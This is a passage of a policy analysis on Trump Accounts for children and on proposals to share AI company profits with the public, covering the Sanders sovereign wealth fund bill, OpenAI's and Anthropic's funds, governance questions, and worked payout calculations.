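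Families have probably contributed to fewer than one in ten accounts so far, but the gaps between those accounts and the rest will compound. In the earlier calculation, two children who both received the seed deposit could reach 18 with $2,854 and $166,654. Britain's smaller scheme had the same problem.

The accounts may not raise total savings much. The government runs a deficit, so it borrows the $1,000 it gives each newborn, and donors' gifts to children reduce their own wealth by the same amount. The Congressional Research Service points out that the $1,000 does not increase the return on further saving, and that families who feel richer because of it may save less of their own money. Others may move savings out of a 529 account. These effects weaken the claim that the programme will turn families into savers, though they don't imply that the $1,000 leaves a child with no savings worse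 off.

### A president's name and a few donors

The accounts are permanent under the law, and the money in them belongs to the children, which should protect it as it protected the money in British accounts. The seed payment is much less secure, because children born after December 31, 2028 will not receive it unless Congress renews it. As in Britain in 2010, the loss would fall on the families of children not yet born.

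Automatic enrolment has a weaker legal basis than the accounts themselves. The law allows the Treasury to open accounts for children but does not require it to, and the current automatic enrolment system depends on temporary regulations that a later administration could replace or let lapse. As recently as June 2026, the Treasury did not intend to use its power to open accounts.

Primack reports that the backers of the accounts, who had called them Invest America Accounts, accepted the president's name as part of the bargaining that got them through Congress. The name may have won the law some votes, but it now puts off parents who dislike Trump, and some Democratic governors have urged them to ignore the name. A future Congress might want to cut the programme because it is so closely tied to Trump. It could also rename the programme, though the White House might resist a new name while Trump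 is in office.

Democrats have less reason to abolish Trump Accounts than the name suggests. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley proposed their own $1,000 accounts for newborns in 2023, and Booker supported Trump's version. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, called it a "smart policy", and California's Gavin Newsom also praised it. A Congress with more Democrats might keep the government's initial deposit but give more to poorer children.

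Donors can't replace the seed if Congress lets it expire. A gift like the Dells' happens once, on the donor's terms, and the children it leaves out have no claim on anyone. Musk has promised every child another SpaceX share each year, which would cost about $8.9 billion a year at the November price, but neither he nor SpaceX has explained how this would work. Congress might also conclude that rich donors have made public money unnecessary.

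Large gifts also create interests that have little to do with children. SpaceX depends on federal contracts and launch licences, and it is giving shares through a programme that carries the president's name. Families that own the shares would have a tiny reason to oppose regulation that lowered the share price. Brokerage firms could gain too. Christopher Brankin, an adviser at the broker Mitrade, told Reuters that the giveaway would create a "massive, financially literate client pipeline" for trading platforms when the children grow up.

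## Proposals to put AI company shares in a public fund

In April 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a national fund that would own assets on behalf of every citizen. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later reportedly offered such a fund 5% of the company. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of every large American AI company. The investor Brad Gerstner wants companies to give shares voluntarily to individuals. Elon Musk and SpaceX decide how many shares children receive and when. By early December no AI developer's shares had gone into a public fund.

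### OpenAI's proposal and the White House

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund, one of a set of policy ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund could invest in AI companies and the wider set of firms that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no investments. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the first money or shares would come from. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reproduces the passage that describes the fund.

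In 2021, Sam Altman suggested that companies above a certain size pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a public fund. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years. His July 2026 offer was far smaller. He proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026).

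Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. By June 2026 he was predicting that stakes in AI companies would make the public "very rich", as Mitchell reported in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (2026). He also expected people to like AI better if they shared in its success, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, according to Semafor reporting cited in Munis's *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (2026). The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted. In June no legal mechanism existed for taking one, Stan wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). An executive order cannot create a national fund, so Congress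 would have to pass a law.

In October Trump suggested a narrower measure, posting that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the surrounding community or its residents. He gave no amount and had not issued an order by early November, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026).

Anthropic has also supported the general idea. In 2025 it listed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible policies for a future in which AI disrupts work very quickly. In June 2026 it was exploring a "digital dividend", paid to Americans out of taxes on the AI sector, according to the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. This would give the public cash without making the state a shareholder. Anthropic has since pledged 5% of its shares to a fund it would set up itself.

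### Voluntary shares for individual accounts

Gerstner hopes AI companies will give out their shares through Trump Accounts. Each child would own their shares, with no pooled fund and no public body deciding what to buy. Bessent prefers a similar approach.

If a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.5 billion at the company's June valuation of $850 billion, were split equally among the 70 million children with accounts, each would get about $607. The Treasury accepts gifts of individual shares only in listed companies, so OpenAI would have to go public first. Adults would get nothing, although most displaced workers are adults. Cannon's proposed Innovation Accounts would cover adults.

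This plan needs no new law and has progressed furthest. The SpaceX pledges follow the same pattern, and Gerstner called Musk's pledge the largest philanthropic gift in history. But companies and founders choose how much to give, and they have no obligation to give again. A company might give generously if it expected a Sanders-style law and nothing if it did not.

### What the Sanders bill would do

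The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with annual sales of at least $200 million from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to the senator's summary of the bill. This includes chip makers and data centre owners as well as companies that train models. Companies would owe the shares 90 days after the bill became law, and younger companies would owe them within 90 days of reaching the sales threshold.

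A company's outstanding shares belong to its shareholders, so the simplest way for the company to pay the tax would be to issue new ones. Sanders describes the result as 50% public ownership, which would require the company to issue as many new shares as it already had. Issuing new shares equal to 50% of those already outstanding would give the public only a third of the company.

The companies would also have to separate their AI operations from everything else within 90 days, so that the public would own part of the AI business alone. The separated AI company could not own shares in, lend to or share directors with a non-AI business, according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Separation would be very hard for a company like Google, whose AI models help to run its search engine. When the US telephone monopoly AT&T agreed to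 break itself up in 1982, the process took two years.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Apart from the chair and vice chair, the members would represent labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and no party could have more than four seats. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but its list of goals does not include a high return.

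Each company would give the fund a mix of share classes that matches what it has outstanding, so the fund would also receive half of any founders' shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision by the other shareholders but could not pass one alone. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, may hold at most 10% of a listed company's votes. If a president could dismiss commissioners at will, the White House might in effect control half the votes in every major AI company.

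Each year the fund would pay 5% of its market value to the Treasury for direct payments "and other measures" to raise living standards, so the bill does not guarantee anyone $1,000. Congress could spend the money on housing or health care. Alaska's legislature now spends most of what it draws from its fund on public services.

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Munis, and the Miami Herald reported that Republicans were sceptical. Congress has not passed it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it after the new one meets in January 2027.

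| | OpenAI and Altman | Gerstner | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of shares | Voluntary, with a reported offer of 5% of OpenAI | Voluntary gifts from companies and founders | Compulsory transfer of half the stock |
| Assets | AI companies and firms that use AI | Shares in whichever companies give | Large AI businesses only |
| Control | Undecided | Individuals own the shares | Seven commissioners with half the votes |
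| Payout | Perhaps direct payments to citizens | Access from the year the child turns 18 | 5% a year, paid to the Treasury |
| Position in December 2026 | No fund exists | Some gifts pledged | Congress has not passed the bill |

### What each person would receive

Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which means the companies together were worth about $14 trillion. The table divides a 5% payout among 340 million people.

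| Stake | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in the Sanders estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | about $7 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | $75 billion to $100 billion | $3.75 billion to $5 billion | $11 to $15 |

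OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it listed, and the range for Anthropic comes from reports before its November listing. A payment of $6 a year would be too small to notice. Altman's offer would matter only if other companies made similar ones or if OpenAI grew enormously.

The Sanders payment would give a family of four more than $4,000, which is a large sum for a poor family. But it would replace little lost pay, since someone who lost a job paying $60,000 would receive $1,030. The payments would total $350 billion, about 2% of the $15.7 trillion that, according to Diamandis, Americans earned in wages and benefits in 2025.

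The $7 trillion figure is also a June valuation. If it includes Nvidia, which was then worth about $5 trillion, a half stake in the company would have made up more than a third of the fund. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% that autumn, which would have cut the value of that $2.5 trillion stake by almost $1.2 trillion and each person's payment by about $175.

### Why the fund would have to sell shares

A fund can easily promise a 5% payout when its assets produce cash. AI developers produce little cash for their shareholders because they spend what they earn, and much of what investors give them, on chips, data centres and research. A company that takes in $10 billion a year and spends $15 billion has to raise the other $5 billion from investors. To pay a $1 billion dividend as well, it would have to raise another $1 billion. Its shares can still be valuable because buyers expect large profits later.

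Munis reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if that continued, he replied "We will see what happens" and pointed out that the public would not have paid for the stock.

The fund could pay out $350 billion a year by selling that amount in shares, less any dividends from established companies such as chip makers. Anthropic's record listing raised $81.3 billion, so the fund would need more than four sales of that size each year. Investors who knew the sales were coming might pay less.

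If the fund sold 5% of its shares a year, the public's 50% holding would fall to about 30% after ten years, and the commission would lose its power to block decisions. The fund would keep its dollar value only if share prices rose about 5.3% a year.

The commission could instead use its votes to press companies for dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest. Or it could borrow against the shares, as Bolivia's pension companies did to pay the first Bonosol. Smaller payouts in the early years would avoid the problem, but Sanders has promised an initial $1,000.

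### The government's stake in Intel

The US government already has some experience as a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. It paid with money that Intel was due to receive anyway, mostly grants under a 2022 law to support American chip making. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

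By July 2026 the investment was worth five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. The gain was about $35 billion, or just over $100 for each American. No American has received any of it, because the gain exists only on paper until the government sells, and no rule directs the proceeds to citizens. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, and notes that the income goes back to the government with no defined use.

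Federal money gave the administration its leverage. In its deals with chip makers, miners and quantum computing companies, it often took shares in return for funds originally meant to come without that condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who kept his job. A company under such pressure may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" transfer. OpenAI and Anthropic depend less on federal grants, but the government can still restrict their models, investigate them or buy from their rivals.

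### When the owner is also the regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, made a similar point to Reuters about the Intel deal. He expects officials to focus on making the investment profitable instead of on the public interest.

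Suppose a safety agency finds a fault in a new model, and delaying its release for three months would cut the developer's value by 10%. If the fund held $500 billion of the developer's shares, the delay would cost the fund $50 billion and reduce each person's payment by about $7 a year. The agency might order the delay anyway, but Treasury officials would have a financial reason to oppose it.

Governments already have a financial interest in company profits because they tax them, at 21% in the US. But they tax all companies, so a government that slows one AI developer through regulation may lose little revenue if customers move to a competitor. Wilkins and Tucker point out that many democracies own parts of large companies, including Renault and Volkswagen. This shows the arrangement is workable, though the French state's stake in Renault has often caused political disputes.

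A state can reduce the conflict between its roles as owner and regulator by keeping regulators away from the fund, buying a broad portfolio and limiting the fund's votes. Norway does all of this, and OpenAI's proposal would allow it. Sanders rejects this approach because he wants the commission to influence what AI companies do. Keeping the two roles separate becomes harder as the public gains more control through its shares.

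Others fear government control of AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it for mass surveillance and to enforce ideological conformity, according to Fortune (2026). Under Sanders's proposal, a future president he distrusts could appoint the commissioners. Non-voting shares would remove most of that danger, but also the democratic oversight Sanders wants.

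### Whether the public has a claim on AI profits

Alaska and Norway saved income from oil under land or sea that the state controlled. According to Leddy, DeHaven objects that AI companies are different because governments never owned what the proposed fund would take.

Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from books, articles, songs and social media posts by millions of people. His summary of the bill quotes Altman as saying that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience". Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, adds that the companies rely on public infrastructure.

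This is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it does not establish how much to pay or who should receive it. Much of the training material came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing. Authors and musicians might say that the companies owe money to them, not to every citizen. The bill would also cover chip makers like Nvidia, whose chips were not made using anyone's books.

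Sanders may not need the comparison with oil, because governments tax many kinds of wealth they never owned. Few people think income tax is legitimate only because the state helped create each salary. The question is then whether a tax of half a company's stock is fair and lawful. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use and to divide some kinds of tax among the states by population. The proposal calls the transfer an excise tax to avoid both rules, but courts would have to decide whether that works.

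A smaller tax paid in stock might be safer. Two law professors have proposed such a tax, according to Reuters. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University, said it would not give the government a controlling stake.

If AI shares fell, the public fund would lose value along with other shareholders and its payments would shrink, though the bill's summary says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares. Existing owners, including state and local pension funds, would bear the cost of the original transfer. If the bill covered the full value of the pension funds' AI-related holdings, they would lose half of it, or about $290 billion to $350 billion, and taxpayers would have to make up much of the loss. The actual loss would be smaller because many of the companies they hold also have non-AI businesses.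 Most of the cost of the transfer would fall on the rich, who own most shares.

### Investment and the Swedish precedent

Investors might put less money into American AI companies if they expected to lose half of a successful one. Suppose investors can buy a start-up for $100 million, and it has a one-in-five chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless. Their expected return is $200 million. Having to hand over half the stock if it succeeded would reduce that to $100 million, the amount they put in, so they would have no reason to take the risk. The tax that Sanders calls one-time would apply once to each new company. Companies would owe nothing until their AI sales reached $200 million, when they would owe half their shares, so some would stay small or split themselves up.

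Under the Sanders bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if Americans continued to manage it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. These rules can deter existing companies from leaving, but they cannot stop founders from starting new ones in London or Toronto instead of California. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and still attracts investment, partly because companies can deduct their investment costs, so the state bears much of the risk. The Sanders bill has no similar provision. Sanders has said that the public must be able to slow AI down, however, so he might not consider lower investment a failure.

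Sweden debated a similar transfer for almost a decade. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the trade union confederation LO, proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds run largely by the unions. A company earning 10% on its capital would issue shares worth 2% of its value every year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years, which is longer than it would have taken under Altman's 2021 idea.

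Business owners' opposition to the plan contributed to the Social Democrats' defeat in 1976 after 44 years in government. The party returned to power in 1982 and passed a much weaker law. About 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. That December, a press photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, in parliament writing a rude verse about the funds.

Five regional wage-earner funds opened in Sweden in 1984. They received money from a tax on higher profits and a small payroll charge, and used it to buy shares on the stock market. Each could hold no more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. Payments into the funds ended in 1990, when the funds owned only a few per cent of the market. A centre-right government won the 1991 election, abolished the funds and gave much of their money to research foundations.

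Swedish share prices rose several-fold during the 1980s, so the funds as enacted did not drive investors away. This is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a 50% tax, because parliament had already removed the part that owners feared most. The Swedish case is more useful for judging whether a fund would last. The funds sent their returns to the national pension system, so no Swede received a payment identified as coming from them, and none lost one when the government closed them.

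### Whether a stake would protect the companies

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier say they think AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect favourable policies worth more in return. They argue that a government that profited when AI companies grew would have a reason to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it was inappropriate. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

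The price of such insurance would be low. If OpenAI's owners gave away 5%, they would break even if friendlier policy made the company worth 5.3% more. Defeating one strict safety law or winning one large government contract might add that much. If they gave away 50%, the company's value would have to double, so the argument is much stronger against Altman's offer than against the senator's bill. Trump's remark that people will like AI better if they share in it also suggests that popularity is part of the purpose. This does not prove that Altman's motives are cynical, and he supported a public stake long before OpenAI was worth $850 billion.

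Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway's dependence comes largely from its oil taxes and its direct ownership of oil fields, not from the shares in its fund. Taxing an industry heavily can also make a government dependent on it, which weakens their case for taxation as the remedy.

They propose pursuing the two aims separately. Taxes would raise the money, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use or a tax on each unit of text that AI models process. Unlike a profits tax, these would collect money even from companies that make losses. But they might raise prices for customers, and they would bring in nothing extra if an AI company's value soared.

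Sanders and Schneier want public institutions to influence how AI develops by building and running their own models, which private companies would have to match or beat. They cite Apertus, a language model built by Swiss researchers on public supercomputers. They admit it does not seriously compete with the leading models but consider it far more transparent. Competing would be expensive, because the leading developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Public AI would also give citizens a service instead of an income, so it could accompany a fund but not replace one.

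### What Americans told pollsters

About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Schena. His version of the question describes such a fund as one that "invests surplus state revenues for long-term savings and economic stability". If respondents saw that description, it may have raised support. It doesn't fit the proposed fund, because the federal government has no surplus and the fund would hold shares that companies had to hand over. The question also didn't mention the cost to pension savers, the break-up of companies or the power of the commissioners.

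Worry about jobs probably explains some of the support. In a Pew survey that Diamandis cites, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two years. People who expect this may favour almost any plan that makes AI companies pay. Asking them to choose between a tax, a 5% stake and a 50% stake would better show which they prefer.

Support for a transfer of ownership can also fall once its opponents start to campaign. In Swedish polls in the early 1980s, after years of argument about wage-earner funds, more people regularly opposed the funds than supported them, and the voters with the most to gain were often unsure.

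## Funds that AI companies set up and control themselves

On October 18, 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. OpenAI already had something comparable, because the nonprofit that founded it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns more than a fifth of the company. At recent valuations the two stakes would be worth over $250 billion together, but neither gives any citizen a share.

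### What Anthropic announced

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline". The money might go to existing nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", and the company mentioned workers hurt by AI as one concern. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

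At the listing price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth about $75 billion. The size of the initial stake is slightly uncertain because it depends on whether the 5% counts newly issued shares, which makes a difference of about $6 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in the listing, and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. Together, the two sales added about 1.4 billion new shares.

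The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will still control any shares it moves there. Other shareholders give something up only when the fund sells shares or gives them away. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement was more an intention to act later than an act now.

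An LLC also has more freedom than a private foundation, which must by law distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, or $3.75 billion on an endowment of $75 billion. An LLC has no minimum and could pay out nothing for years. It can also disclose less about its spending and make payments that a charity can't. A charity may give cash to people in need, but it could not easily send the same cheque to everyone in a country. Anthropic gets no immediate tax advantage from the LLC, because it can claim a deduction only once the shares pass to a public charity.

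### The 2% rule, worked through

Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the baseline. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, pointed out that the announcement also left unclear how to count the 50% steps. Each step could be half of the original baseline or a 50% rise on the previous step.

Suppose the baseline is the $1.5 trillion listing value, and the company's value doubles and then doubles again. If the board adds the full 2% every time, the fund would own the following:

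| Company value | Each step is half the baseline | Each step is 50% above the last |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 5% ($75 billion) | 5% ($75 billion) |
| $3 trillion | 9% ($270 billion) | 7% ($210 billion) |
| $6 trillion | 17% ($1.02 trillion) | 11% ($660 billion) |

On the first reading, a new step comes every $750 billion, so the company reaches two steps by $3 trillion and six by $6 trillion. On the second, the steps come at $2.25 trillion, about $3.4 trillion and about $5.1 trillion.

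If the baseline were the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round, the listing alone would have raised the company's value by 55%, enough for the fund to receive the first extra 2%. The fund could then already hold 7% of the company, worth $105 billion.

The rule would cost other shareholders fairly little. If the fund reached 17% of a $6 trillion company, their combined holding would be worth about 3.5 times what it was at the start, instead of four times if the fund had stayed at 5%. But the board decides whether the fund gets the extra shares, so it could stay at 5% forever.

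### Who would run Anthropic's fund

An LLC's owner normally writes its rules and can change them, so control of the fund depends on who controls Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and is owned by a company that the seven co-founders run. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

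According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust picks four of the seven directors and the general vote picks three. Existing trustees appoint new ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could also approve the 5% alone if the stockholder vote comes after the listing and needs only a simple majority.

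The trust gives people outside the company some influence over the board, and its trustees may look after the fund conscientiously. But the public has no role in choosing them, and they do not have to consult anyone who might receive the money.

Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company promised details in the coming months. On November 22, after the listing, Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) still described the 5% as a plan.

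Anthropic's own legal form offers limited help. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said this gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to strike that balance, and they must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth.

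### The other pledges

ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's figure that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That total combines different kinds of promises. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, or about 8% of the company at the October share count. The remaining 7% or so presumably comes from employee pledges and the company's matching gifts.

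At the listing price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, more than the fund. But the company told investors in the filing that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. The founders can choose any charity and any date. They can also give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to vote the controlling share, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At least one founder plans a gift to Trump Accounts, but most of the money will probably go to causes the founders already favour, such as global health.

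Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they see both great danger and great promise in what they are building.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit came to own a minority stake

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors less. Any returns above those caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

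In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI did not say how many.

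OpenAI has since raised about $122 billion by selling new shares. Unless the Foundation received some of them, dilution has cut its stake to roughly 22%, worth about $190 billion at the company's $850 billion valuation.

The Foundation has much stronger control rights than a 22% shareholder normally has. It appoints every director of the company and can dismiss any of them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the Foundation's board may not be much of a check on the company. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and investors may press for changes to the Foundation's rights.

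### Why critics say the public lost out

Charitable assets in the United States must by law serve the public, and state attorneys general can sue to protect them. OpenAI therefore needed California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. In April 2025 a group of former employees, academics and others asked the two attorneys general to block a plan under which the nonprofit would have lost control. Dozens of California charities also argued that the state should make OpenAI pay the full value of the nonprofit's interest to independent charities. OpenAI then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general allowed the deal with conditions on safety and governance, but the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns.

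Whether the public lost money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Leaving dilution aside, suppose the capped claims of investors and employees had totaled $1 trillion, a made-up number.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
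| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old arrangement was worse for the nonprofit if OpenAI did moderately well and far better if OpenAI became the most profitable company in history. In the second case, AI would have taken over much of the work people now do for wages, so the public would need the money most. I think the critics are right about this, though the caps were less solid than they looked. OpenAI had reportedly decided in 2023 to let them rise by 20% a year, which would raise a cap of 100 times the original investment to about 620 times within ten years.

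OpenAI defended removing the caps by saying it could not raise enough money with them in place. Altman also argued that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but no longer did once several were competing. If competition holds profits down, returns would rarely have reached the caps.

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise, before they are rich, to give away a rising share of any profits above a set fraction of the world's output. No major AI developer has made such a promise, and OpenAI has dropped its caps on investors' returns, which came closest to one.

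### What the Foundation has spent

The OpenAI Foundation has said it will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, but has not given a timetable. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to expand its grantmaking. That is about 0.5% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, a tenth of the rate the law requires of private foundations. The Foundation has been a public charity, so that rule has not applied to it.

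Part of the reason is that the Foundation holds almost all its wealth in shares of a company that has not listed and pays no dividend, so it can't easily turn them into cash. Anthropic's fund will have listed shares, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that shareholders should expect no dividends, so it too will have to sell or give away stock to do anything. Each also depends on the value of a single company. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on their second day of trading, which would have taken about $7.5 billion off a 5% stake.

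### What a citizen could ask of these funds

| | Right to a payment | Who can change the rules | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None | Anthropic, as sole owner | The company's auditors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | Its own board, within conditions agreed with two states | Public tax return and state attorneys general |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Only to what the legislature approves each year | Legislature, or voters for the principal | Published audits |
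| Norway's Oil Fund | None | Parliament | State auditors and a public list of investments |

Public funds give citizens barely more of a right to payment than company funds do. Alaskans learned in 2017 that they had no automatic right to the dividend, and Norwegians never had one. But Alaskans who meet the eligibility rules all get the same amount, and the Zobels could go to court when the state tried to pay newcomers less, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can choose recipients however they like.

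Voters can also remove politicians who change a public fund's rules, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its board. Alaskans and Bolivians have voted out such politicians, though doing so did not always bring the money back.

Anthropic's auditors will check that the accounts are accurate, as they would for any listed company, but will not judge whether the grants did any good. An LLC does not have to publish a list of its grants, whereas the OpenAI Foundation must name the recipients of its larger grants in its yearly tax return. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips).

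Such a fund could also be captured without any theft. A charity for displaced workers that was funded by Anthropic shares would have reason to go easy on Anthropic, and the charity's income would rise as the company sold more of the software that displaces those workers.

### The case for acting sooner

The companies can reply that a private fund does not have to wait for a legislature. Anthropic argues that the pace of AI progress may call for bolder approaches and that its fund will be flexible enough to try them. Public funds have been slow. Alaskans waited six years for their first dividend, Connecticut's baby bonds started two years late, and Congress has not yet passed a bill on AI shares.

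A private fund can also pay people abroad, which no national fund is likely to do. The charity GiveDirectly already sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, and it has spent months preparing to handle much more money. Recipients who don't have a phone can buy one from the charity for about $15, usually deducted from their first payment, and GiveDirectly has been building up its supply. A grant from an AI company could reach a family in a poor country through that system long before any government agreed to share AI profits across borders.

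Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies imply at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about as much as a public fund would pay out each year from a 5% stake in all the companies covered by the Sanders bill. But the donors would decide where the money went, and intended giving often arrives late or not at all.

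These funds could distribute money quickly, but so far they mostly haven't. The OpenAI Foundation took only about three months from opening applications to naming its first 208 recipients, but the grants were tiny compared with its wealth. Anthropic has not yet announced any payments from its fund. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

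## One stake paid out in four ways: a worked comparison

Suppose the US government owns $1 trillion of shares in AI companies, somewhat more than 5% of all the companies the Sanders bill would cover. The country has 340 million people, 73 million of them children, and 3.6 million births a year. The shares return 5% a year after inflation, so all the amounts below are in today's prices. The government could sell the shares to citizens, give them away, keep them in a permanent fund that pays a dividend, or use the same fund to open accounts for newborns.

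### Four uses of $1 trillion

If the government sells the shares at a 20% discount and one adult in five buys, about 53 million buyers pay an average of $15,000 each for shares worth $18,700, a gain of about $3,700. The average buyer of South Korea's growth fund invested a similar sum, but a household without savings could not. The 287 million people who don't buy get no shares. The government collects $800 billion, which would give everyone about $2,350 if it were paid out equally. British governments instead put the money from their share sales into the general budget.

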